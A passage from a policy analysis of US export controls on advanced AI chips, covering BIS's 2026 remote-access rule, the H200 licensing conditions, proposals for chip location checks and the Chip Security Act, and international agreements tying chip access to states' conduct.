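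A supplier may need a licence even if its customer stays below the line. BIS can require one by sending an is-informed letter if it sees an unacceptable risk that chips will end up in a data centre that exceeds the limit. For example, a supplier whose customer rents out 8 million TPP could receive a letter because officials expect the customer to expand. This power is somewhat narrower than the general one BIS used for the H20, because the risk has to concern the use that the rule restricts.

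The Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS chose the first five because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but it did not set a level of smuggling or a number of violations that would put another country on the list. In *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, Wang (2026) emphasises how much discretion this gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

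BIS has been just as open-ended about foreign governments that tolerate evasion. It says it will watch for them and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower export-control status for the country, or Entity List entries for the people and firms involved. The Malaysian government, for example, can tell from this that the United States wants more enforcement, but not how much would be enough.

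Even the calculation depends on judgement. Sites are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", and digital connections count as well as physical ones. Most large cloud companies connect their sites in some way, so an operator has to decide how much sharing makes two sites count as one. In 2023, BIS took a narrower view of a similar question, saying that computers connected over long distances through the internet were not the type that would meet its definition of a supercomputer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

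Lawyers also differ on whose use to add together. WilmerHale reads the rule as counting all the access that companies from the listed countries receive at a data centre. Katten describes access for a single such company, and recommends tracking the total for each group of related customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site, their combined 14.2 million TPP exceeds the threshold on WilmerHale's reading. On Katten's reading, each company is counted separately and stays below the threshold at 4.7 million. The rule's plural wording, "to or for companies", fits WilmerHale's reading better.

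A Chinese company could also stay under the threshold by splitting its demand among suppliers. The count applies to a data centre or a linked group of them, so the company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators and have 2,100 in all. It would have trouble using them together for one training run unless it connected them, and it is unclear whether sites connected by the customer would count as linked.

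### The recommender exemption and the 90-day deadline

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that picks videos on a social media site or products in an online shop. BIS said these systems do not pose the same security risks. Greenberg Traurig notes that a system that generates any new text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

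This exemption depends entirely on use, because the chips that recommend videos can also train a language model. A data centre with 5,000 H100s could go from exempt to in breach by changing what it runs, with no change in its TPP. BIS will have to rely on the supplier's report and whatever inspection it can arrange abroad. Katten also found a conflict within the rule. The operative text exempts recommender systems, while the preamble says data centres serving them may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence.

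The same 90 days apply to other data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to companies from the listed countries. They must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027 to continue, or face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not specifically define "significant" here, although it seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. BIS also did not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. Whether a data centre meets the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS works. Legal 500 says it is unclear what happens to a data centre that applies on time but has no licence when the 90 days end.

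### Past deployments

Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips sent to such companies. It says the phrase also covers chips for a data centre if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or was to be the exclusive or primary remote user. Lawyers object most strongly to BIS applying this reading to earlier years. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement under this reading to disclose their violations.

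The National Law Review objects that this makes the restriction retroactive. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that before November 2026 American controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries, citing BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing.

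BIS can distinguish the old opinions, which dealt with the service that a data centre provides, from the 2023 control, which deals with the export of the chips. A supplier could in principle ship chips to Malaysia "for" a Chinese company that would use most of them. But BIS's statements in October 2023 make its position look weak. In the notice that introduced the headquarters requirement, BIS told the commenter who had asked about rented computing power that it "continues to evaluate" a regulatory response, which it would have had less reason to say if the notice already restricted the practice. BIS also supported the House's bill on remote access, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers. The bill has not become law, so the firm doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule.

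The May 2026 guidance adds to the confusion. It did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had, but six months later BIS was inviting some of those data centres' suppliers to report themselves.

The 50% test is as precise as the 12,000,000 threshold, but BIS published it in 2026, so it gives companies fair notice only for later conduct. A supplier in 2024 could not have applied it. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told data centre operators earlier in November that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China. So the test was already influencing the industry shortly before BIS published it, though far too late for data centres built in the previous three years.

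### How far the number limits discretion

The 12,000,000 threshold limits officials most when the customer is small. A data centre in Germany that rents 100 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company can work out that its supplier needs no licence. If BIS objects to the arrangement, it has to send a letter or amend the rule, and either would apply only to later transactions. Before November, the supplier would have had to guess how BIS might interpret "for an entity".

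For larger customers, exceeding the number means only that officials' approval is needed. Officials can approve 5,000 H100s for one Chinese company's use and refuse 1,000 for another's without contradicting anything they have published. The number matters even less in Malaysia or Brazil, because most shipments there need a licence regardless of size.

BIS can also change the threshold about as quickly as it set it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on ECRA to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027 and may revise the threshold afterwards, but it does not have to.

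Even when a rule is exact, officials also choose when to enforce it. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

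Outsiders mostly can't see who has passed a published threshold, so publishing it does little to help them criticise such delays. Anyone can calculate that 758 H100s are over the threshold, but only the data centre, its suppliers and perhaps BIS know how many H100s a Chinese company is renting. The monthly reports on shipments to American-owned data centres in the five countries also go to BIS, not the public.

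BIS could publish totals without naming anyone, for example how many applications it received for data centres above the threshold and how many it approved. A commenter asked for such figures in 2023, including how many licences were still pending and how many were issued with restrictive conditions. BIS replied that the law generally requires it to withhold licensing information to protect business secrets, unless it determines that release is in the national interest.

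## Access granted on conditions

A trigger can also loosen a control. BIS can refuse exports of a chip by default but consider allowing them if the exporter proves something about the chip, the buyer or the sale. A supplier that wins sales by proving its chips are secure will look for the evidence itself, and may pay for better security. By contrast, the remote-access rule depends on what a supplier knows about its customer, so the supplier has little reason to find out more than BIS requires. A supplier seeking approval also has a reason to exaggerate, so officials need a way to check its claims.

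The incentive works only if access depends on meeting the condition. Suppose a security feature costs a chipmaker $50 million to develop, and access to a market is worth $200 million in profit. If the feature raises the chance of access from 30% to 80%, it is worth $100 million on average, and the chipmaker develops it. If the chipmaker thinks it already has a 60% chance without the feature, the feature is worth only $40 million, and the chipmaker doesn't develop it. The calculation is the same as for deterrence, with a reward in place of a penalty. Vague conditions can weaken the incentive by lowering the chance of access for a company that has developed the feature. A government known for making exceptions also weakens it, because a company without the feature then has a better chance of access.

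### The conditions on the H200

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips but roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of exports to buyers in China and Macau if the chips are below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The exporter must also certify a long list of other facts, or the old presumption of denial still applies.

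The table sorts the main conditions in BIS's rule, plus a charge that the government imposed separately.

| Condition | Measurable or a matter of judgement? |
|---|---|
| Performance below both limits | Measurable from the chip's specifications |
| Testing by an independent American laboratory | Measurable: the laboratory tests a sample that it picks from each batch |
| Sales to China of no more than half the product's US sales | Measurable from the company's shipping records |
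| No delay to any American customer's order | Partly measurable: a delay is a fact, but its cause is often arguable |
| No diversion of factory capacity from American customers | Judgement: it depends on what the factory would otherwise have made |
| No military or weapons use, and no barred parties | Partly measurable: officials can check names against lists, but not intentions |
| Customer checks and physical security at the buyer's site | Judgement: the exporter describes them, and the rule sets no pass mark |
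| A list of remote users from China and seven other places | Partly measurable: BIS can see the list but not who is missing from it |
| No transfer of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | A question of fact, but very hard for anyone outside the data centre to check |
| A 25% charge (separate from the rule) | Measurable: customs officers collect it |

The cap is more generous than it sounds because it is based on all American sales since the product's launch. A chipmaker that had sold a million units at home could apply to send 500,000 to China at once. CNAS (2026) calculated that China could acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips this way, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. That figure implies past American sales of about 1.8 million.

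The testing requirement also gives the government a way to collect the 25% charge. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia first has to bring the chips there from Taiwan, where they are made. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the government collects the charge when the chips arrive for testing. A laboratory in Taiwan could have measured the chips equally well, but then there would have been no import to tax.

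An exporter that meets every condition is entitled only to a review without a presumption of denial. BIS calls the policy discretionary and gives no criteria for the final decision. It can also disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", which suspends the easier review for that laboratory's clients until they find another. The rule therefore defines fairly well what triggers the easier review, but not what triggers the grant of a licence. BIS still expected the rule to bring 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

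A Chinese company's data centre in Beijing can qualify for case-by-case review, but the same company's data centre in Singapore faces a presumption of denial, even though American officials could inspect the Singapore site much more easily.

### Strict enforcement and loose enforcement

*The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable. It argues that the conditions will protect nothing unless BIS enforces them faithfully, which would block most sales.

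The supply conditions would block many sales to China if BIS enforced them faithfully. The exporter must certify that these sales will not delay "any existing or new orders" from American customers for any of its advanced chips, and will not use factory capacity that could have made similar or better chips for those customers. Nvidia had largely stopped making Hopper chips to concentrate on the newer Blackwell generation. In March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it was restarting production of the H200, a Hopper chip, to fill Chinese orders. While American companies are waiting for chips, a factory probably could not make more H200s without using capacity that American customers wanted. Nvidia could answer that the capacity was unsuitable for newer chips or that nobody had booked it, but a BIS official would have to take much of that on trust.

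BIS can hardly enforce conditions on use. If a Chinese cloud company promises to keep military users off its H200s, American inspectors can't visit to check without Beijing's cooperation. CNAS judged the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a paper from the AI policy research group IAPS, is subtitled "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement".

The dilemma is less convincing for the performance limits, the laboratory test and the cap, because BIS could fully enforce all three and still allow hundreds of thousands of sales. But the test mainly guards against Nvidia shipping a better chip than it declared, which few people expected. The concern was who would use the chips, and BIS has no good way to measure that. The cap limits the total damage, but how much depends on its level, and CNAS points out that the administration can change the rule or approve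 exports above the threshold at any time.

The administration's case depends less on the customer checks. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued in a BIS press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials also seem to have concluded that a complete ban was pushing China to develop its own chips faster. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports their reasoning that H200 sales could slow that effort, while the United States would keep its lead by withholding Blackwell and the still newer Rubin generation. On this view, the performance ceiling, which BIS can enforce, matters far more than the promises about users.

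That argument is coherent if the aim is a commercial and technical lead, but it does little to address the concern about military use, which was the original reason for the controls and which the certifications still cover at length.

### What BIS licensed and what reached China

Nvidia said on February 25, 2026 that it had a licence for small quantities of H200s but had earned nothing from them. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but Nvidia had still not delivered any.

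BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records from a House committee reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The total is close to the maximum CNAS estimated the cap would allow, although the two figures may not count exactly the same chips. This suggests that the conditions held back few licences.

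China's economic planning agency limited imports of the chips by requiring its own approval for each purchase. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* compares this system to the American one. The agency let ByteDance and Tencent bring in about 10,000 H200s each in the summer, but most of the rest of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The Chinese government restricted imports because it wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and reportedly also because it feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States. That route allowed the US government to collect its 25%.

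In a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, two unnamed people said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this covers every licensed Hopper product, not just the H200. Even if all of those sales were H200s, they would amount to only 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had sold many more in earlier quarters, or much of the stockpile was unsold, or the sources were wrong.

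On November 17 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Meanwhile, CNA reports that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Some of those orders may not be delivered, but the buyers evidently saw a use for a weaker chip that did not depend on the H200 policy.

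Few H200s reached the data centres where the conditions on use would matter, so they are a poor test of whether conditions protect anything. They are a better test of the administration's argument about dependence, because Beijing seems to have understood that cheap access to American chips might weaken its own industry, and rationed them.

Congress may now fix part of the policy in law. In January a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would require a licence for chips above one threshold and bar countries of concern from getting chips above a higher one. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, endorsed a post's claim that the bill would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional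 leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave decisions about the H200 to officials.

### A smaller allowance unless the chip is secure

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, proposes attaching the condition to the chip instead of the sale. The proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, covers countries that smugglers might use to get chips to China. Burga opposes selling even secure chips to China or Russia, because a determined government that had the chips could probably defeat their security. The H200 rule takes nearly the opposite approach, since it relies on promises from buyers in China.

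Burga's proposal starts from the AI Diffusion Rule's licence exception, which allowed each company in a middle-tier country about 1,700 H100s a year, worth some $42.5 million. The exception had no limit per country, so a smuggler could get another allowance by registering a new shell company for a few thousand dollars. Burga would cut the allowance to 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s, in countries where diversion seemed most likely, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and Thailand. A company could get the full 1,700 H100s only if the chips carried a "High Security" certificate from BIS.

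A smuggler who wanted 10,000 H100s needed six shell companies under the old allowance and would need 50 under the new one. Even at $5,000 each, 50 shells would cost only $250,000, compared with $250 million for the chips, so the lower cap would not make smuggling unprofitable. It would, however, force smugglers to make many more purchases, any of which might attract attention. It would also give Nvidia a reason to add security features, because each customer that could use the full allowance would be worth another 1,500 chips a year, or $37.5 million in sales.

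To earn the certificate, a chip would need at least one of two tamper-resistant features. The first would let the exporter and BIS check regularly that nobody had moved the chip to a forbidden place. The second would make the chip much less useful for forbidden work, for example by slowing its links to other chips. Exporters could apply based on the first feature 60 days after the rule came out, and based on the second after ten months, because it needs more engineering work.

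The proposal tightens the control on ordinary chips and, for certified chips, restores only the allowance exporters already had. If smugglers broke the security on certified chips, the United States would therefore be no worse off than under the old allowance, provided officials had not relaxed other checks in the meantime.

In November 2026 BIS removed the exception that Burga wanted to amend, along with a programme for approved data centres in which location checks could already count as a safeguard (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Four of the five countries that WilmerHale lists as newly subject to licensing were on Burga's list, so a Malaysian company can no longer import even 200 H100s without a licence, however secure the chips are. The exemption for American-owned companies depends on who owns the company rather than on any feature of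 the chip.

Burga's idea could still work after the change. BIS could, for example, give certified chips a presumption of approval in the five countries and keep case-by-case review for the rest.

### What signal delay can show

A location check based on signal delay measures how long a chip takes to answer a short query, or ping, from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the server.

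Suppose that an exporter says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable, so the chip can't be in China. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip might be in China or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow network. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the check can prove that a chip is close to a server but not that it is far away.

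The server must also verify that the right chip answered. Chips can prove this with a secret cryptographic key stored inside them. A smuggler who extracted the key could have a computer in Malaysia answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. According to rebuilding.tech, this would be very difficult at scale, because it might require extracting a separate key from each of thousands of chips and timing all their replies precisely.

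Disconnecting a chip is much easier. The silence would alert BIS, but chips also go silent when they break, sit in storage or run on networks that their owners keep off the internet. If smugglers took and disconnected 500 of 100,000 exported chips, and 1% of the others were silent for innocent reasons, BIS would see about 1,500 silent chips, of which only a third had been smuggled. BIS would still have far fewer chips to search than the original 100,000.

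The method locates a chip only to within an area tens to hundreds of miles across, which protects privacy but means it can hardly distinguish a chip in Hong Kong from one in Shenzhen. More seriously, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. An H100 that is confirmed to be in Kuala Lumpur every month could spend all its time training a model for a company in Beijing, the arrangement BIS wrote its November rule to restrict. Location checks can therefore support a trigger based on where a chip is, but not one based on its use.

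### A formula or a certificate

Burga prefers to let officials decide whether a chip should get a certificate, mainly because some of the best security features do not exist yet. If BIS wrote a precise specification now, it might end up rewarding chipmakers for a feature that turned out to be easy to defeat. BIS could instead state the goal and let companies choose how to reach it. Companies would have to prove that their features worked, for instance by paying outside experts to attack them, so BIS, which has too few staff, would not have to do its own testing. One approval would cover every identical chip, avoiding the delays of reviewing each shipment.

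This is a good argument about officials' ignorance, but it leaves out the company's uncertainty. Developing a secure chip can take years, and under the draft text the company would be rewarded only if the result were "to the satisfaction of" BIS and other departments, which could later revoke the certificate at their discretion. In the earlier example, a chipmaker that put its chance of approval at 50% instead of 80% would value the feature at $40 million, less than the cost. BIS could reduce that doubt by publishing its reasons each time it granted or refused a certificate, so that later applicants knew roughly what would pass.

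Burga allows for a formula where engineers already understand the mechanism, as with location checks. BIS could, for example, require a chip to respond to an approved server near the chip's declared address within a set number of milliseconds at least once a month. A chipmaker could test its chips against that requirement before applying.

The proposal's precedent fits the formula better than the certificate does. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive technical data from the normal export restrictions if the sender protected it with strong enough encryption. Consultants told their clients to meet the standard, and the State Department later adopted a similar exemption for military data. The large American cloud companies now advertise compliant services. rebuilding.tech treats this as proof that a conditional exemption can spread better security through an industry, and the exemption probably did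 help. But good encryption was already widely available in 2016, and a company could find out for itself whether it met the standard, without waiting for an official to be satisfied. A stolen chip with a location check also still computes, unlike encrypted data, which is useless to a thief without the key.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make security a requirement for every covered chip that goes abroad instead of a way to earn a larger allowance. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. By December 4 House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and on December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval it needed, according to Eastland. It isn't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for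 half a century.

Supporters describe the bill as a mandate for location checks. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports their case, which rests on smuggling prosecutions and a House committee's finding that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The March text was looser. It gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had diverted a chip, as far as practicable with techniques feasible when the bill became law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce would choose from about four options, only one of which was location pings. Rehman criticises another option, "periodic" inspection, because a buyer who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026)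 adds that existing business practices could count as a mechanism, and that the commerce secretary could waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, although they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. On November 30, with the bill close to passing, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence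 software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits.

The industry may have had honest doubts about reliability, since a feature that works in a laboratory can fail across a million chips. Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports its position to an American company. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and a Malaysian bank might have similar worries. But the dispute is also consistent with the industry's incentives, since a company gains by arguing that little is feasible when a requirement depends on feasibility. Under Burga's scheme, the same company would have earned a larger market by showing that it could do more.

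Burga objects to a blanket requirement mostly for immature features, and the proposal accepts one for location checks. The requirement would also cover chipmakers that do not care about the extra sales. Its effect will depend on which mechanism Commerce picks. Monthly pings would give exporters a fairly precise test to meet, but if Commerce accepts the customer checks and inventories that companies already keep, exporters may have to do little more than describe them.

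## Triggers tied to a state's conduct

The conditions on the H200 concerned the chip, the exporter and the buyer, and none required the Chinese government to do anything about AI. The US government could instead make access to chips depend on another government's conduct. Possible triggers include staying outside an agreement on AI, committing a named act such as stealing a model, and exceeding a limit on training runs or on what a model can do.

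Such a trigger works only if other governments can observe the conduct, attribute it to the state and date it. If the aim is coercion, the state must also be able to reverse what it did, or it has no obvious way to earn relief. A nuclear test meets the first three conditions well, because instruments detect the explosion within minutes and show where it happened. Most conduct involving AI is harder to observe, attribute and date.

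| Candidate trigger | Can others observe it? | Can they attribute it to the government? | Can they date it? | Can the state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying outside an agreement | Yes, from the public list of members | Yes | Yes, to the day | Yes, by joining |
| Stealing model weights | Often not, since the owner still has the original | Rarely with certainty | Often only roughly | No, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
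| Large-scale copying through a model's outputs | Partly: the developer sees the questions but not their purpose | To companies more easily than to the state | Roughly | It can stop the copying, but the trained model remains |
| Tolerating smuggling | Smuggling, sometimes; tolerance is an inference | Only by showing what officials knew | Often years late | It can start enforcing, but the chips have arrived |
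| Passing a limit on training runs | Yes with inspectors, otherwise mainly for large data centres | Usually, unless the chips are rented abroad | Yes, from the data centre's records | Partly, by stopping the run and deleting the model |
| Passing a limit on capability | Only by testing the model | As for training runs | Only after the test | Partly, as for training runs |

### Staying outside an agreement

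The best-known membership trigger is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required each member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing-country members could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. Members also agreed to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object to the list had to stop importing the products from non-members.

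The economist Scott Barrett has used the protocol to explain how trade measures can draw states into a treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the mechanism as a tipping point, because each new member shrank the market open to non-members until joining was almost unavoidable. In an invented example, joining costs a country 10, and losing trade with every other country would cost it 25. When members make up 30% of the market, staying out costs 7.5, so the country stays out. At 50%, staying out costs 12.5, so the country joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the remaining non-members. The tipping point is 40%, where staying out costs as much as joining.

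Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members also lose trade when they shut out non-members, so non-members may expect them to relent. Members of the ozone treaty had a selfish reason to enforce its trade ban, because it kept foreign factories from taking over the business that their own were giving up.

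Terms other than the trade restrictions also made the treaty easier to join. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay compliance for ten years, and there was a financing mechanism, which the OECD puts among the treaty's main innovations, though it also calls the use of trade restrictions novel. Duncan Brack's 1996 study still concluded, according to its publisher Routledge, that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting signatories.

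Even this trigger depended partly on conduct. The original text, reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1989), let members keep importing from a non-member if a meeting of the parties found that state in full compliance. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* include one on Colombia. A later paragraph in UNEP's text counts a state as a non-member for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. An AI agreement could copy both provisions, so that a country that kept to the training limits without signing would not lose access to chips.

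Chips, unlike refrigerants, have very few suppliers. The United States and a handful of allies could deny Brazil or Malaysia the best chips without waiting for a critical mass of countries to join an agreement. They have much less power over China. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market this year, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. If China stayed out of an agreement, it could also sell to other non-members, so the market outside the agreement would not shrink in the way that made the Montreal Protocol work.

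### The draft superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It was drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Chip sales within and between member states would have a presumption of approval, and sales to everyone else a presumption of denial. Even members could buy chipmaking machines only with the agreement of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The reason for this restriction is that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a state must give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during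 that time the others may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

The draft's limits on training are exact. They count FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, a run is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it.
- Further training of a model that predates the agreement is banned above 10²³.

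Members must also declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (253,440 TPP, about a forty-seventh of the threshold in BIS's November rule) and open it to monitoring. This requirement supports the limit on training runs because a cluster small enough to go undeclared is poorly suited to a banned run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

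These numbers are a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which nobody could safely test for, so it presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

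Like BIS's chip thresholds, the limits would become outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. That trigger is much vaguer, because officials would have to judge which methods bring superintelligence significantly closer. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could also change the limits immediately, for up to 30 days without the Council's approval, so a developer could face a lower limit from one day to the next.

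The draft requires judgement mainly after a suspected breach. A state that suspects another member notifies it, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council can then find a violation and require extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. But the Council acts by consensus, so China and the United States could apparently each block a finding against themselves. Surprise inspections also require consensus.

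The draft gets around that veto by letting any member act alone on "credible evidence" that a state is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or imminently intends to. Except in emergencies, the member should try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, before turning to sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. Like the clause that restored UN sanctions on Iran, this trigger is loosely defined and no single state can veto it. The drawback of both is that a government that has kept within every numerical limit can still face penalties because a rival doubts its intentions.

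The draft requires a state that sabotages or bombs a data centre to publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop. It does not expressly require this for the trade restrictions that come earlier, although they are the measures most likely to last for years and most need a stated end.

### Chips treated like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

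Under the proposal, a seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Inspectors would compare the declared stock with what they found, cameras would monitor the chips between visits, and officials would confirm that old ones had been scrapped. If a company declared 1,000 chips and had 900, it could face fines, prosecution or a ban on future shipments. Such a shortfall is easy to observe and date. However, the trigger applies to whoever holds the chips, and the proposal aims mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. The hope is that China would guard its own chips for the same reason that Russia guards its uranium.

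This treatment suits uranium better than chips. A foreign customer can rent chips and use them over the internet, which is impossible with uranium. The degree of enrichment also shows how close uranium is to being usable in a bomb, but the number of chips is weak evidence of what their owner is doing with them.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage in rivalry between great powers. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. The ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities.

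The ladder clarifies the response far more than the trigger. They write that a project is at risk if "any" rival thinks it poses an unacceptable risk, but no government can know in advance what every rival will think. They class defining escalation thresholds as an open-ended problem and suggest inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Tertrais advised against being vague about both the line and the consequence, and the ladder specifies only the consequence.

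Hendrycks and colleagues' example ladder also complicates any plan to punish the theft of model weights, because it lists theft alongside covert sabotage as a way a state might respond to a threatening project. The United States could hardly accept theft as a normal move between rivals and also cut off chips because of it. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that protecting weights from the most capable states is implausible, since it could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. If several states steal weights, a theft trigger mostly punishes the ones that get caught. Such a trigger also has no natural exit condition, so the penalty would have to run for a fixed term or end in return for something else.

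### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique". They objected to "industrial-scale" and "malicious" distillation but did not give a figure for what counts as industrial scale.

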